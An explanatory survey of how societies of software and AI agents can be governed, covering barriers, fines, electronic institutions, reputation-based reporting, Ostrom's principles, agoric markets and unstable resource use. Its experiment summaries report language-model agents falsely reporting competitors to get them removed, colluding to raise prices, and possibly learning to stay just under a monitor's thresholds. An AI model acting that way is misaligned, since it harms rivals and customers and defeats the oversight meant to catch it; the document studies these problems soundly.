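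Suppose ten vans a year have an emergency in which using the bay would be worth $500, while any other van would gain $20. A barrier prevents all ten emergency stops, a loss of $5,000. A $100 fine charged to every offender deters only the ordinary vans. If the barrier costs nothing and no van delays an ambulance, the fine is the better choice as long as monitoring costs less than $5,000 a year.

Regimentation also makes it harder to find out whether a norm is needed. IRON relied on violations to identify unnecessary traffic norms, and there are no violations when a barrier stops every van.

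Barriers work better for prohibitions than for obligations. The city can close a street to Castle's van, but it has no comparable way to make the van deliver a chilled parcel within 90 minutes. The city has to check whether the parcel arrived on time and respond if it did not.

### One message through an electronic institution

Regimentation is easier when agents act only by sending messages, because software can check each message before passing it on. Electronic institutions work this way. Their designers specify the roles and rules in the graphical editor ISLANDER, and the AMELI software applies the resulting file while the agents run. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, stress that the same software can run any institution specified in ISLANDER, so designers can change the rules by loading a new file.

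One example is a market in which buyers and sellers both submit prices. The specification divides the market into scenes, which are meetings with their own protocols. Traders wait in a meeting room until enough of them want the same goods, then move to a trading room as buyers or sellers. For each scene, the designers specify how many agents may hold each role, which messages are allowed at each stage and which stage follows.

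AMELI assigns every visiting agent a governor, a program that relays all its messages. The visitor can't contact anyone in the institution directly. Another program, the scene manager, keeps track of what has happened in the scene. If Heron's agent wants to make a bid, the message takes this route:

1. Heron's agent asks its governor to submit the bid.
2. The governor replies that it accepts the request for processing, refuses it as incorrect or does not understand it.
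3. If the governor accepts the request, it forwards the bid to the scene manager.
4. The scene manager checks whether the rules allow this bid from a buyer at this stage, given what the traders have already said.
5. If they do, the scene manager updates the scene and sends the bid to the governors of the agents it is addressed to, which pass it on. Heron's governor reports success.
6. If they do not, the bid goes no further, and Heron's governor reports the failure and the reason.

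Esteva and colleagues describe a run in which a buyer called BIGWire tried to bid for 0 units at 18 euros. The bid broke a constraint in the specification, so the scene manager rejected it and BIGWire's governor notified the buyer that the action had failed.

AMELI can block a bid that breaks the rules, and a rejected message needs no sanction because it has no effect on the market. When a buyer accepts an offer, the buyer's governor records an obligation to pay, watches for the payment, and removes the obligation once the buyer pays. This tracking does not ensure that the buyer will pay.

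This control also takes extra computing, since the institution must run a governor for every agent and a manager for every scene. AMELI can spread these programs over several computers. It cannot check anything the traders tell each other outside the institution.

### Forbidden commands and forbidden states

Software has less control over physical conditions than over messages. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) considers agents that control heating and other building systems. A checker between the agents and the equipment can block a forbidden command, but it may not be able to keep the building out of a forbidden physical state.

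Suppose a flat must not get colder than 18°C. The checker can refuse a command to turn off the heating on a cold night, but the temperature may still fall to 16°C if a tenant leaves a window open or the boiler fails. The checker may also approve a command because its model of the building wrongly predicts that the flat will stay warm.

Ghoroghi therefore argues that the system needs a safe fallback when it refuses a command and monitoring after it approves one. Someone also has to audit the checker, because its model can be wrong. Regimentation reduces the need for monitoring here but does not remove it.

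When agents share equipment, the checker needs a rule for dividing spare capacity as well as a safety limit. Suppose a cable has 10 kilowatts to spare and three agents each request 4. The checker can approve any two requests but not all three. If it approves them in order of arrival, each agent has a reason to ask early, even for power it may not need.

### When compliance pays

Where the city relies on sanctions, a utility-maximising agent will compare the gain from a violation with the expected loss. Let *g* be the gain, *s* the sanction, *p* the probability that a violator receives it, and *q* the probability that a compliant agent receives it because of a false accusation.

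A violator expects g − ps, and a compliant agent expects −qs. Compliance therefore pays when −qs ≥ g − ps, or

(p − q)s ≥ g

Suppose Heron's van would gain $10 by overstaying in a loading bay. The fine is $30, and the city catches 40% of violators. If the city never fines vans that leave on time, overstaying raises the expected fine by 0.4 × $30 = $12, so Heron does better to leave on time. If the city also fines 10% of the vans that leave on time, overstaying raises the expected fine by only (0.4 − 0.1) × $30 = $9, so Heron does better to overstay.

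Raising the fine to $34 would make compliance pay again, since 0.3 × 34 = $10.20. But an innocent van would then lose an average of $3.40 per stop, and some firms might stop using the bays. Reducing false accusations to 5% would also make compliance pay with the fine at $30, because 0.35 × 30 = $10.50. If the city fined innocent and guilty vans equally often, no fine would be large enough.

The condition assumes that an agent knows these probabilities, cares only about its expected gain and considers one violation at a time. It also treats false accusations as accidents, although a competitor may make them on purpose.

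### Reports from competitors

A platform with many agents may ask them to report each other because it can't watch them all. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* tests this idea in three simulated environments:

- Marketing agents write posts about products, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourites.
- Pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and five simulated users vote for the better answer.
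- Fishing agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish and restocks naturally unless they take too many.

The norms are based on Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. Agents compete for 15 rounds, and an agent that the platform removes earns nothing for the rest of the run. The first two environments have 16 to 64 agents, and the lake has 4 to 20.

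Half the agents in each run were bad actors. The researchers created one kind by training the model Qwen3-Next-80B on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They trained the corresponding good agents on good advice and secure code. They created three other kinds of bad actor with different prompts. One prompt told agents to win at all costs, one hinted at abusing the reporting system and one explicitly told them to abuse it. The four kinds of bad actor and three environments made 12 settings, and the researchers ran each with eight random seeds. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, judged which agents had actually broken the norms.

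At first, the platform removed every reported agent. The agents trained on bad advice and code made many false reports about competitors, though nobody had trained or told them to. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the lake environment, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing an agent that overfished left more fish for the others. Agents prompted to win at all costs were less selective, and their false reports removed most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

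The researchers then tried four other rules. Under Checked, a small language model examines each report before the platform removes anyone. Backfire keeps this check, but the platform removes the reporter if the checker rejects the report. This discourages lies but punishes an honest mistake as severely as a lie.

RepVote gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports. If the checker has accepted *v* of them and rejected *f*, the reputation is

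(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A newcomer starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the platform checks the accused once the score reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough to start a check, but an agent with a record of false reports needs others to report the same agent.

An agent can protect its reputation under RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones. After ten of each, its reputation is 12/23, or about 0.52. EscRepVote makes each new false report more damaging than the last by replacing *f*, the number of false reports, with k(1 + 2 + … + f), where *k* is a penalty factor. With k = 3, the same agent's reputation falls to 12/178, or about 0.07.

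The table shows how well each rule separated agents that broke norms from those that did not. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The first three score columns are for the bad actors created by training.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest score in any of the 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
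| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and in eight of them it needed less checking than Checked. Backfire did best in five of the six settings where prompts encouraged agents to abuse reports, because agents that often lie soon reveal themselves. But Backfire also removes good agents that make mistakes. A platform whose operators don't know what kind of bad actor to expect would do better with EscRepVote.

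In terms of the compliance condition, reputation lowers *q* by giving less weight to reports from known liars. The experiment mainly measured which agents the platform removed, so it provides little evidence on whether the threat of removal makes agents behave better. Removed agents also could not return under new names with fresh reputations, and bad actors could not attack the checker.

### Fines in a simulated market

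Two papers called *Institutional AI* look at enforcement that does not depend on reports from competitors. The theoretical paper argues that training can leave a model with goals its developers did not intend, so the system around the model should also make compliance the agent's best option. The experimental paper tests this in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises.

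The experiment has two firms and two goods, and each firm can make one of the goods more cheaply. It builds on earlier work by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of each good was 100 minus half its total output, and a unit cost one firm 40 to make and the other 50. If the firms compete, the cheaper producer of each good makes about 47 units, the other makes about 27, and the price is about 63. If each firm makes only its cheaper good, it produces 60 units and the price rises to 70. Each firm's profit rises from about 1,444 to 1,800 a round, at the customers' expense. The firms can reach this division by watching each other's output, without exchanging messages.

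The researchers compared three versions of the market. The first had no rules against collusion. The second added a written ban to each agent's prompt but had no way to enforce it. The third used a governance graph, a public list of the states a firm can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A firm starts as active, can move to warned, fined and suspended, and can return to active.

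A program called the Oracle uses fixed thresholds, and no language model, to look for signs of collusion in public market data. It checks whether firms change output together, keep their outputs unusually similar, dominate separate goods or specialise too much. Another program, the Controller, then applies the sanctions that the graph allows and records them in a permanent log. Fines are 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Two rounds of improvement earn a credit that can reduce a fine by one level. Before each round, both firms receive a notice with their status, the possible penalties and advice on how to recover.

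*Institutional AI* uses the compliance condition with no false accusations, *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the probability that collusion is caught, *S* is the expected loss from sanctions, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. In the example above, Δπ is about 356, and a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630. This fine would deter collusion only if the Oracle caught it at least 56% of the time. With a 100% fine, catching it 20% of the time would be enough.

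The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs for each version of the market. The researchers graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by comparing concentration and specialisation with the levels expected under competition.

| | No rules | Written ban only | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
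| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph reduced the average grade for all six pairs. The written ban lowered it from 3.20 to 2.40 for the Grok pair but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for the GPT-5 Mini pair.

The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The results are therefore more consistent with firms adjusting after a sanction than with the threat alone preventing violations. The notices may also have helped, since they included advice on how to recover and the written ban did not. The main comparison cannot separate the effect of this advice from that of the fines.

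The researchers set the Oracle's thresholds to avoid false accusations, accepting that it would miss some early collusion. The Controller also refused 244 requests for suspension because the signs of collusion had not lasted long enough. These choices keep *q* low, but a firm could evade detection by learning to stay just below the thresholds, as the paper acknowledges. Because the final grades use the same kinds of measure as the Oracle, some of the improvement could come from firms learning to look competitive. The fall in profits does not rule this out, since fines also reduce profits.

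### Ostrom's principles as software

The Cournot firms had no say in the rules, thresholds or fines. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage shared resources themselves, in countries including Spain, Switzerland and Japan. She found that many of them avoid exhausting the resource without private ownership or outside control, although standard game theory predicts that self-interested users will exhaust it. She also identified eight principles that the lasting arrangements had in common.

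Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012), in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, turned six of them into rules that a computer can run:

| Ostrom's principle | How the software handles it |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | A gatekeeper admits members, and only members may request a share. |
| 2. Rules that suit local conditions | The method of allocating shares can change with the supply. |
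| 3. Users help to change the rules | Members vote on the allocation method. |
| 4. Monitors are users or accountable to them | A member checks the supply and what others take. |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties increase with each offence. |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Members can appeal against a sanction. |
| 7. Outside authorities respect the users' control | The simulation has no outside authority. |
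| 8. Larger systems contain smaller ones | Pitt and colleagues leave this for later research. |

The rules are written in the Event Calculus, a logic for tracking how events change what is true. Suppose a member asks for 50 units, is allocated 30, but takes 50. The monitor's report raises the member's offence count to 1. The head of the institution can then impose a sanction that takes away the member's power to request more. The head can later restore that power, but the offence stays on record, so another one can lead to exclusion. If the member wins an appeal, both the sanction level and the offence count go down by one.

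The rules also distinguish power from permission. An official may have the power to exclude any member but be permitted to do so only after that member has committed enough offences. An exclusion without permission would take effect, but the official would have violated the rules.

Pitt and colleagues tested the rules with 100 members and 20 outsiders sharing a supply of up to 10,000 units, which refilled at varying rates. They ran each combination of principles 100 times. At first every member obeyed, but half the outsiders stole. With strict border checks alone, the supply ran out after about 140 steps. Adding an allocation method helped about a fifth of the runs last more than twice as long. When members could also vote on the method, all 100 runs lasted to the end, because members reacted to shortages faster than an outside authority that reviewed the method every 50 steps.

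These three principles were not enough once half the members took more than their share and some made honest mistakes. Four fifths of the institutions collapsed before step 140, and the rest lasted little more than 300 steps. Monitoring, graduated sanctions and appeals address this problem. In the simulation, a member loses access for 5 steps after one offence, 10 after two and 15 after three, and faces exclusion after that.

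The compliance condition helps explain why the amount of monitoring matters. When supplies are plentiful, a member requests an average of 50 units in 90% of steps. Taking 20% too much gains it 10 units, while being denied access for five steps loses it 5 × 0.9 × 50 = 225 units. If the monitor checks 10% of members at each step, the expected loss is 22.5 units, which exceeds the gain. Checking only 1% reduces the expected loss to 2.25 units, so cheating becomes worthwhile. But each check uses 50 units of the shared supply, so checking 10 of the 100 members uses 500 units a step.

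Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind, which is a strong claim to base on one simulation. In the model, the monitor never makes a false report, whereas the competing language-model agents often did. The simulated agents can also become more compliant after a sanction, so whether sanctions work is partly determined by how the agents were designed.

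### Whether a fine can motivate a program

Wagner raises the more basic objection to sanctions that software lacks the natural reasons people have to avoid losing money. In a note, Wagner quotes Miller and colleagues' remark that programs "are not hurt, when they go broke".

A fine can change what a program does without hurting it. If Heron's agent subtracts fines from its profits when it compares plans, a large enough fine will make it leave the bay on time. It needs no feelings about money to do this, just as it needs none about distance to choose a shorter route. The Cournot experiment supports this, since the models colluded less in the market with fines, although the notices may have contributed.

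The objection is stronger if the agent's instructions don't mention fines. Suppose Heron has told its agent only to deliver as many parcels as possible. The agent will keep overstaying, but Heron will have to pay the fines. If the agent overstays 200 times in a month, and each overstay earns $10 but carries a 40% chance of a $30 fine, Heron gains $2,000 and expects to owe $2,400, so it has a reason to change the agent's instructions. Similarly, Wagner expects that when a program breaks contracts, it serves some motive of its programmer or user, which gives the other side a way to influence it.

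Sanctions that work through the owner are slow, since the agent may block bays for a month before Heron reads the bill. They also depend on finding an owner who can pay. A firm could run each van through a new agent with an empty account and abandon the agent after its first fine. The city could respond by requiring a $30 deposit before an agent uses a bay, or by registering every agent under a named owner. Ghoroghi points out that an institution's sanctions work only if agents value something it controls. A carrier that is leaving the city tomorrow, for example, has little reason to care about losing access to the bays next month.

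Holding someone to account involves questioning them about what they did, not just collecting a fine. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) examines what software agents would need in order to give accounts of their actions and demand them from others. It draws on public administration research to describe three phases: an agent reports what it did, the other side questions the report and the agent defends itself, and the other side reaches a judgement.

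Suppose the city accuses Castle's van of staying in a bay for 25 minutes. Castle's agent replies that a fire engine blocked the exit and supplies the van's position records. The bay steward asks when the fire engine arrived, checks the answer against the street camera and cancels the fine. Castle's agent can take part in this exchange only if it kept the right records before anyone accused it.

Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals that others can hold it accountable for, because it wants to avoid sanctions. Holding an agent to account can also lead to remedies such as correcting the error, compensating the victim or changing procedures to prevent a repeat. If Castle's van had blocked Heron's without an excuse, Castle could pay Heron for the delay and correct its agent's schedule. The agent can explain what happened, but Castle, as its principal, has to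 provide the money.

A hearing improves enforcement only if it separates honest explanations from false ones. In the loading-bay example with a $30 fine, the city catches 40% of violators and wrongly fines 10% of innocent vans, so overstaying raises a van's expected fine by $9. If hearings reduce these rates to 38% and 2%, the increase becomes $10.80, and complying is more profitable than overstaying. If guilty agents invent convincing excuses and the rates fall to 30% and 2%, the increase is only $8.40. The city would wrongly fine fewer vans, but Heron would have even more reason to overstay.

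## Property, contract and markets as rules for software agents

Fines and hearings help the council ration bays that every van may use. It could instead sell each bay to an owner, who would charge vans by the minute. Heron's van could then stay for 25 minutes if the time was worth the price, and nobody would have to judge whether that was too long. Wagner proposes a liberal order for software agents that likewise relies on ownership and trade.

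The order rests on two general rules. The exclusion principle gives each agent a protected sphere of things that others may not use without its consent. The contract principle lets agents choose their trading partners and requires them to keep their contracts. Neither rule sets a goal for anyone, so each agent can act on knowledge that no central authority has.

Wagner defines an actor as free to the extent that somebody cannot predict what it will do. A liberal order therefore has to work with unpredictable agents. Wagner does not require an agent to be benevolent, know everything about the system, maximise utility or carry somebody else's rules in its code, although designers often build in these properties.

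The usual fence in software is encapsulation, which prevents one program from reading or changing another's internal data. Encryption protects data that leaves the program. A digital watermark, which marks data as somebody's property, is a weaker fence because it does not prevent copying. It helps the owner prove theft afterwards, so it is useful only if somebody punishes thieves.

Agents can then trade whatever the property rules protect. For example, Heron's agent could sell Castle's agent a day's access to its traffic data. Making sure both sides keep the contract is harder, because a programmer can build an agent to break its promises. Wagner relies on incentives, including each agent's freedom to trade with others instead.

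### A server and its visitors

Wagner's main example is an agent that manages an Internet server. Several thousand times a day, it must decide whether to admit an unknown information-retrieval agent, which may browse, buy, alter or steal the server's contents. It bases its decision on how earlier visitors of the same kind behaved.

Suppose an honest visitor brings the server 2 cents and a thief costs it 10. If a share *s* of some kind of visitor steals, an average visit is worth

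2(1 − s) − 10s = 2 − 12s

The server should admit visitors of this kind only if fewer than one in six steals. If it admits 100 and 30 steal, it loses $1.60 and learns to keep out others of the same kind. Wagner regards such losses as an investment in better decisions. The visitors learn too, because those that steal lose access to servers they may want to use again.

The server's method is hard on the 70 honest visitors, because it now excludes all visitors of their kind. It also stops the server from learning whether that kind has improved, unless the server occasionally admits a few. A thief may return disguised as a different kind of visitor. If stealing became so common that servers stopped producing information, Wagner would treat it as an emergent problem and adjust the general rules, for instance by raising the fine for unauthorised use.

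Wagner claims that unpredictable individuals can make the whole system predictable, because they adapt to each other and many of their surprises cancel out before they accumulate. This is plausible if the surprises are independent. Suppose 10,000 agents visit a server each day and each has a 5% chance of stealing, whatever the others do. There will be about 500 thefts a day on average, and between roughly 457 and 543 on 95% of days.

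Suppose all 10,000 agents run on the same language model, and a flaw makes them all steal on one day in twenty. The average is still 500 thefts a day, but the number on any given day is either 0 or 10,000. Wagner's claim therefore holds only if the agents differ from one another. Strange Loop Canon's *Homo Agenticus sapiens* describes today's AI agents as much less varied than people, partly because the same model can act as buyer, seller and auditor.

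### How a program buys computation

Wagner takes the idea of encapsulation as property from Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*. They called their proposed systems "agoric", after the *agora*, the Greek marketplace. In their account, programmers had already reinvented property rights without noticing. As programs grew, one part would change shared data that another part relied on, so programmers began giving each part data that only it could change. Miller and Drexler wanted to extend this protection to the machine's resources:

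| What a program can own | What the fence prevents | What it can trade |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Other programs reading or altering its data | Data |
| Access | Strangers contacting a program without an introduction | The right to contact a program |
| Resources | Other programs using processor time or storage at its expense | Processor time and storage |

Under the access rule, Heron's agent can contact a map service only if the agent's creator gave it access, another program that had access passed it on, or the agent created the service itself.

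Ordinary computers often give no user a fixed share of processor time. Under a common method called round-robin scheduling, every running process gets an equal turn. If four firms each run one process, each firm gets 25% of the processor. If one of them, Heron, starts five more, it gets six turns in nine, or 67%, and each of the others drops to 11%. The other firms can do the same, and the machine then has to manage many more processes without doing any more useful work.

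In an agoric system, the owner of the processor charges for its use. A program that forecasts traffic pays for its processor time and charges Heron's route planner enough to cover the cost, perhaps with a royalty for whoever wrote it. The planner passes the cost on to Heron. Prices also help programs choose between resources. Suppose recalculating a forecast costs 1 cent, eight customers an hour ask for it, and storing the answer costs 5 cents an hour. Storing it is cheaper than spending 8 cents an hour on recalculating it. If the price of storage rises to 10 cents an hour, the program should delete the answer and free the space for somebody else.

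*Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) describes how programs could buy processor time at auction. A program waiting for the processor is not running, so it cannot raise its own bid. Drexler and Miller therefore have bids rise automatically. For example, if a backup job opens at 2 cents and its bid rises by 1 cent a second while other programs keep bidding 9 cents, it wins after just over seven seconds. As in the telephone auction, it pays only the second-highest bid, 9 cents. A cap on opening bids makes it harder for newcomers to keep jumping ahead of waiting programs.

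Programs pay landlords rent for storage, and a landlord evicts any program that cannot pay. A program that others depend on can charge them a retainer to cover its rent. Rent also removes unused programs that refer to each other across firms. Suppose an old program on Heron's machine and one on Castle's refer to each other, and nobody uses either. Neither machine deletes its program, because the other program still refers to it. If the programs have to pay rent, they can pass money back and forth but earn none from outside, so both eventually run out and are evicted. However, when several clients depend on the same program, each has a reason to let the others pay the retainer.

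In *Markets and Computation*, small programs would join together in something like a firm and work under central direction, while the firms traded with each other. The paper does not recommend trading everything, because negotiating and accounting for a very small job can use more resources than the job is worth. Miller and Drexler, unlike Wagner, see no moral case for the freedom of simple programs. They favour giving programs choices only where prices lead the programs to serve everyone else.

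### What nobody can fence

Wagner accepts that his order can fail through externalities, which are effects on people outside a contract. If Heron and Castle agree to swap parcels beside a hospital entrance, both firms save money, but their vans delay ambulances. The contract principle protects the two firms, whose consent it requires, but not the patients. Software has an advantage over vans here because, as Miller and Drexler point out, activity inside a computer need not affect programs that have not agreed to it.

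Wagner also worries about shared resources that no one can keep others from using. Public websites are a recent example. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) cites a case in which crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, competed for training data from small code-hosting sites and accidentally knocked some offline by sending too many requests.

Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, has introduced a service that lets owners charge crawlers for access. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a way to make agents pay for the costs they impose on others. Wagner's server could use the service to restrict access and charge for it, but it would still have to tell a crawler from a human reader.

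In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four language-model agents share an energy reserve. Each produces surplus electricity by day and needs power at night. The agents drew the reserve down too far, even though sustaining it was possible and compatible with their longer-term goals. Separate accounts, from which each agent could withdraw only what it had put in, would protect the reserve, but an agent that had a bad day could no longer draw on the others' surplus. Shared rules of the kind Ostrom studied would still allow this.

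### Why late information causes oscillations

The use of a resource can be unstable even when access to it is clearly defined. *Distributed Computation as an Economic System* (Huberman and Hogg, 1995), which Wagner cites on this problem, compares networks of programs with human markets because both consist of many participants with imperfect knowledge. In its model of agents competing for resources, delayed information can cause swings in resource use that never settle.

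Suppose 20 vans use two identical charging stations, North and South, and a van's waiting time in minutes equals the number of vans at its station. In each round, two vans move from the station that a public report shows as busier to the other one. If the report shows equal numbers, no vans move. North starts with 12 vans and South with 8. If the report is up to date, two vans move in the first round, leaving 10 at each station, and no vans move after that.

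Now suppose the report is always two rounds old, and the numbers had been steady before the vans began to react:

| Round | Vans at North, according to the report | What vans do | Actual number at North | Actual number at South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Two leave North | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | Two leave North | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | Two leave North | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 10 | Nobody moves | 6 | 14 |
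| 5 | 8 | Two return to North | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 6 | Two return to North | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 6 | Two return to North | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | Two return to North | 14 | 6 |
| 9 | 10 | Nobody moves | 14 | 6 |
| 10 | 12 | Two leave North | 12 | 8 |

The vans reach the ideal division in round 1 but then overshoot it, because the report still shows 12 at North. From then on, the number at North swings between 6 and 14 and back every ten rounds, even though no agent has lied, broken a rule or misread the report. The average wait rises from 10 minutes to 10.8, and in the worst rounds vans at one station wait 14 minutes while those at the other wait 6. If the report is four rounds old, the number at North swings between 2 and 18.

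Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, give the general equation for a large number of agents and two resources:

df/dt = −α[f(t) − ρ(f(t − τ))]

Here *f* is the share of agents using the first resource, α is the rate at which agents reconsider, and τ is the delay. The function ρ gives the probability that an agent will prefer the first resource, given the old value of *f* it sees. If τ is zero, *f* moves steadily towards the point where the share of agents preferring the first resource equals the share using it. With a delay, agents correct an imbalance that may no longer exist, so *f* can oscillate regularly or chaotically.

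Faster reports would help the vans, but they may not calm markets in general. *Are large complex economic systems unstable?* (2010) quotes a history of financial panics that found little evidence that better communications make financial markets docile. Supply can also lag behind prices because of delays that better communication can't remove, such as the time it takes to build another charging station.

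### Calming the market

One remedy is to have agents react in different ways. *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991) proposes rewarding agents for effective strategies, so that more of them adopt whatever works. For example, some vans might use older records. Once the ten-round charging cycle is established, a record from ten rounds ago matches the current numbers exactly, while a two-round-old report is wrong. As more vans use the older record, fewer overshoot and the cycle weakens.

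In Youssefmir and Huberman's example, agents could choose among 100 strategies with delays between 5 and 45 time units. At first, 99% used the shortest delay and the system was chaotic, but it settled down as agents switched strategies. This supports Wagner's hope that agents will adapt to each other. But in simulations with 5,000 agents, the market did not always stay stable. Many mixtures of strategies kept it stable, so agents drifted among them. Occasionally they drifted into an unstable mixture, and a burst of volatility followed before the market settled again. When agents switched strategies more often, the market recovered faster but also became unstable more often.

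In an open system, nobody can make newcomers use varied strategies, so Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008), in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, change the resources instead. Each resource randomly rejects some requests, and more when it is busier, which sends the agents elsewhere. In one simulation with 20 agents and two resources, jobs took an average of 160 time units with current information and 167 when the information was 100 units old. With the old information, random rejection reduced the average to 161, although it turned away about a third of requests. It also made completion times more variable when information was current, so a later version rejected requests only after it detected oscillations.

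The delay can also be in the institution that supervises the agents. Itkin (2026) models agents that benefit from radical behaviour and face punishment based on an out-of-date alarm. Above a critical delay, an otherwise stable population starts to oscillate, even without an outside shock or malicious agent. For instance, if the city raises its fines in response to last month's violations, it may punish agents most severely after they have improved. Wagner's advice to adjust the general rules therefore works only if the regulator reacts quickly enough or changes the rules gradually.

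More capable agents do not necessarily avoid these problems. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), language-model agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a resource with a fixed capacity. They often did worse than if they had tossed coins, and more capable agents overloaded the system more often. The effect of using a variety of models and letting agents learn seems to depend on scarcity. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), doing so increased overload when resources were scarce but reduced it almost to zero when resources were plentiful.

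The format of a public report can change how a group of agents behaves. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed agents on a circle and let them move forward, stay or move back after reading the others' relative positions. When GPT agents read numerical summaries, every matched population moved into alignment at both strengths of interaction, but none did when they read histograms. Claude agents showed the opposite pattern at the stronger interaction setting. The task was not a market, but the result is relevant to the charging stations, where vans must not all move together. The council would have to test its report on the models that the firms use.

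### How separate agent markets should be

These instabilities matter more if they can spread beyond the agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with each other, and classifies such economies by two properties. An economy is intentional if somebody designed it and emergent if it grew out of many separate decisions to use agents. It is permeable if it and the human economy can affect each other, and impermeable if they cannot.

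| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergent** | Firms and customers gradually let agents trade for them in existing markets | Agents trade mainly among themselves because dealing with people is impractical |
| **Intentional** | A designed market where agents buy real goods for people | A simulated market with invented firms and customers |

Permeability is a matter of degree, since a completely sealed economy would be no use to anyone outside it. Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly permeable economy to emerge by default, and this worries them. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs are thought to have triggered a sudden collapse in share prices. A similar crash among AI agents could cost people their savings if nothing separated the agents' economy from the human one.

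A special currency for agents might partly separate their trading from the open economy. Suppose two people's assistants want the same hotel room. One could give up the room in return for agent currency, then spend that currency on a request that matters more to its user. If the price of rooms in agent currency collapsed, controls on exchanging it for ordinary money could limit the damage. But no single firm can create this separation, because its competitors could keep trading in the open economy.

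Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources. The auction would aim for a result in which nobody would rather have another user's purchases and leftover currency than their own. Equal budgets would limit the advantage of wealth, but users with better agents would still have an advantage, as Anthropic's Project Deal showed.

A deliberately designed market can still produce what Hayek called a spontaneous order, if its designer writes the rules and lets the agents decide their own trades.

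### Which economic theorems survive

The standard theoretical case for markets includes the two welfare theorems. Under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome (the first theorem) and can reach any Pareto-optimal outcome if somebody first redistributes what people own (the second). Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask what happens when AI agents buying for users misunderstand what those users want.

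Suppose 1,000 agents buy coffee, and each misjudges by $1 what a bag is worth to its user. If half guess too high and half too low, the errors may cancel out in the market price, but some people still get coffee they don't want and others go without. If every agent guesses too high, the price rises and growers plant more coffee that nobody wanted. Hadfield and Koh identify two conditions that together prevent prices from being distorted this way. The market must be large enough that each buyer has little effect on the price, and the agents' errors must be independent and average zero. The second condition is doubtful when many people use the same model, for much the same reason that Wagner's claim about predictability is doubtful.

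A model by Ely and Szentes produces a more extreme failure. Machines can produce either goods for people or more machines, and some "mutant" machines tend to more than replace themselves. If buyers cannot reliably tell the mutants from useful machines, the mutants take over in every stable equilibrium, and human consumption falls to zero. This is a theoretical possibility, not a forecast, but it shows that voluntary trade is not enough when traders cannot tell what they are buying.

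Software also makes some agreements easier. Hadfield and Koh describe research on agents that can read each other's source code before they act. In the double-parking problem, Heron could use a program that parks in the bays if Castle's program is identical and double-parks otherwise. If Castle uses the same program, both firms get 3. If it uses any other, Heron double-parks and Castle gets at most 2. Neither firm gains by switching, so they can cooperate without a fine or a second meeting. But each firm has to reveal its program and prove that it is running that program. Agents built on language models are less suited to this, because their behaviour is hard to predict from their code and parameters.

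### Cheaper transactions and new frictions

Following Ronald Coase, Miller and Drexler argued that firms exist because markets are costly to use. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to cut this cost by searching, negotiating, writing contracts and checking compliance very cheaply. Firms might then buy services that were once cheaper to provide in-house. Customers might compare every offer instead of only a few, which would reward producers for quality more than for persuasive advertising.

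When agents make an action easier for each person, they can leave the whole group worse off. Suppose 100 drivers each apply to three of the city's 50 delivery firms, so a firm receives six applications on average. If agents remove the effort of applying, all the drivers may apply to all the firms. Each firm then receives 100 applications, though there are no more jobs or drivers than before. An application also no longer shows that the driver particularly wants to work there. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for such actions or limiting them.

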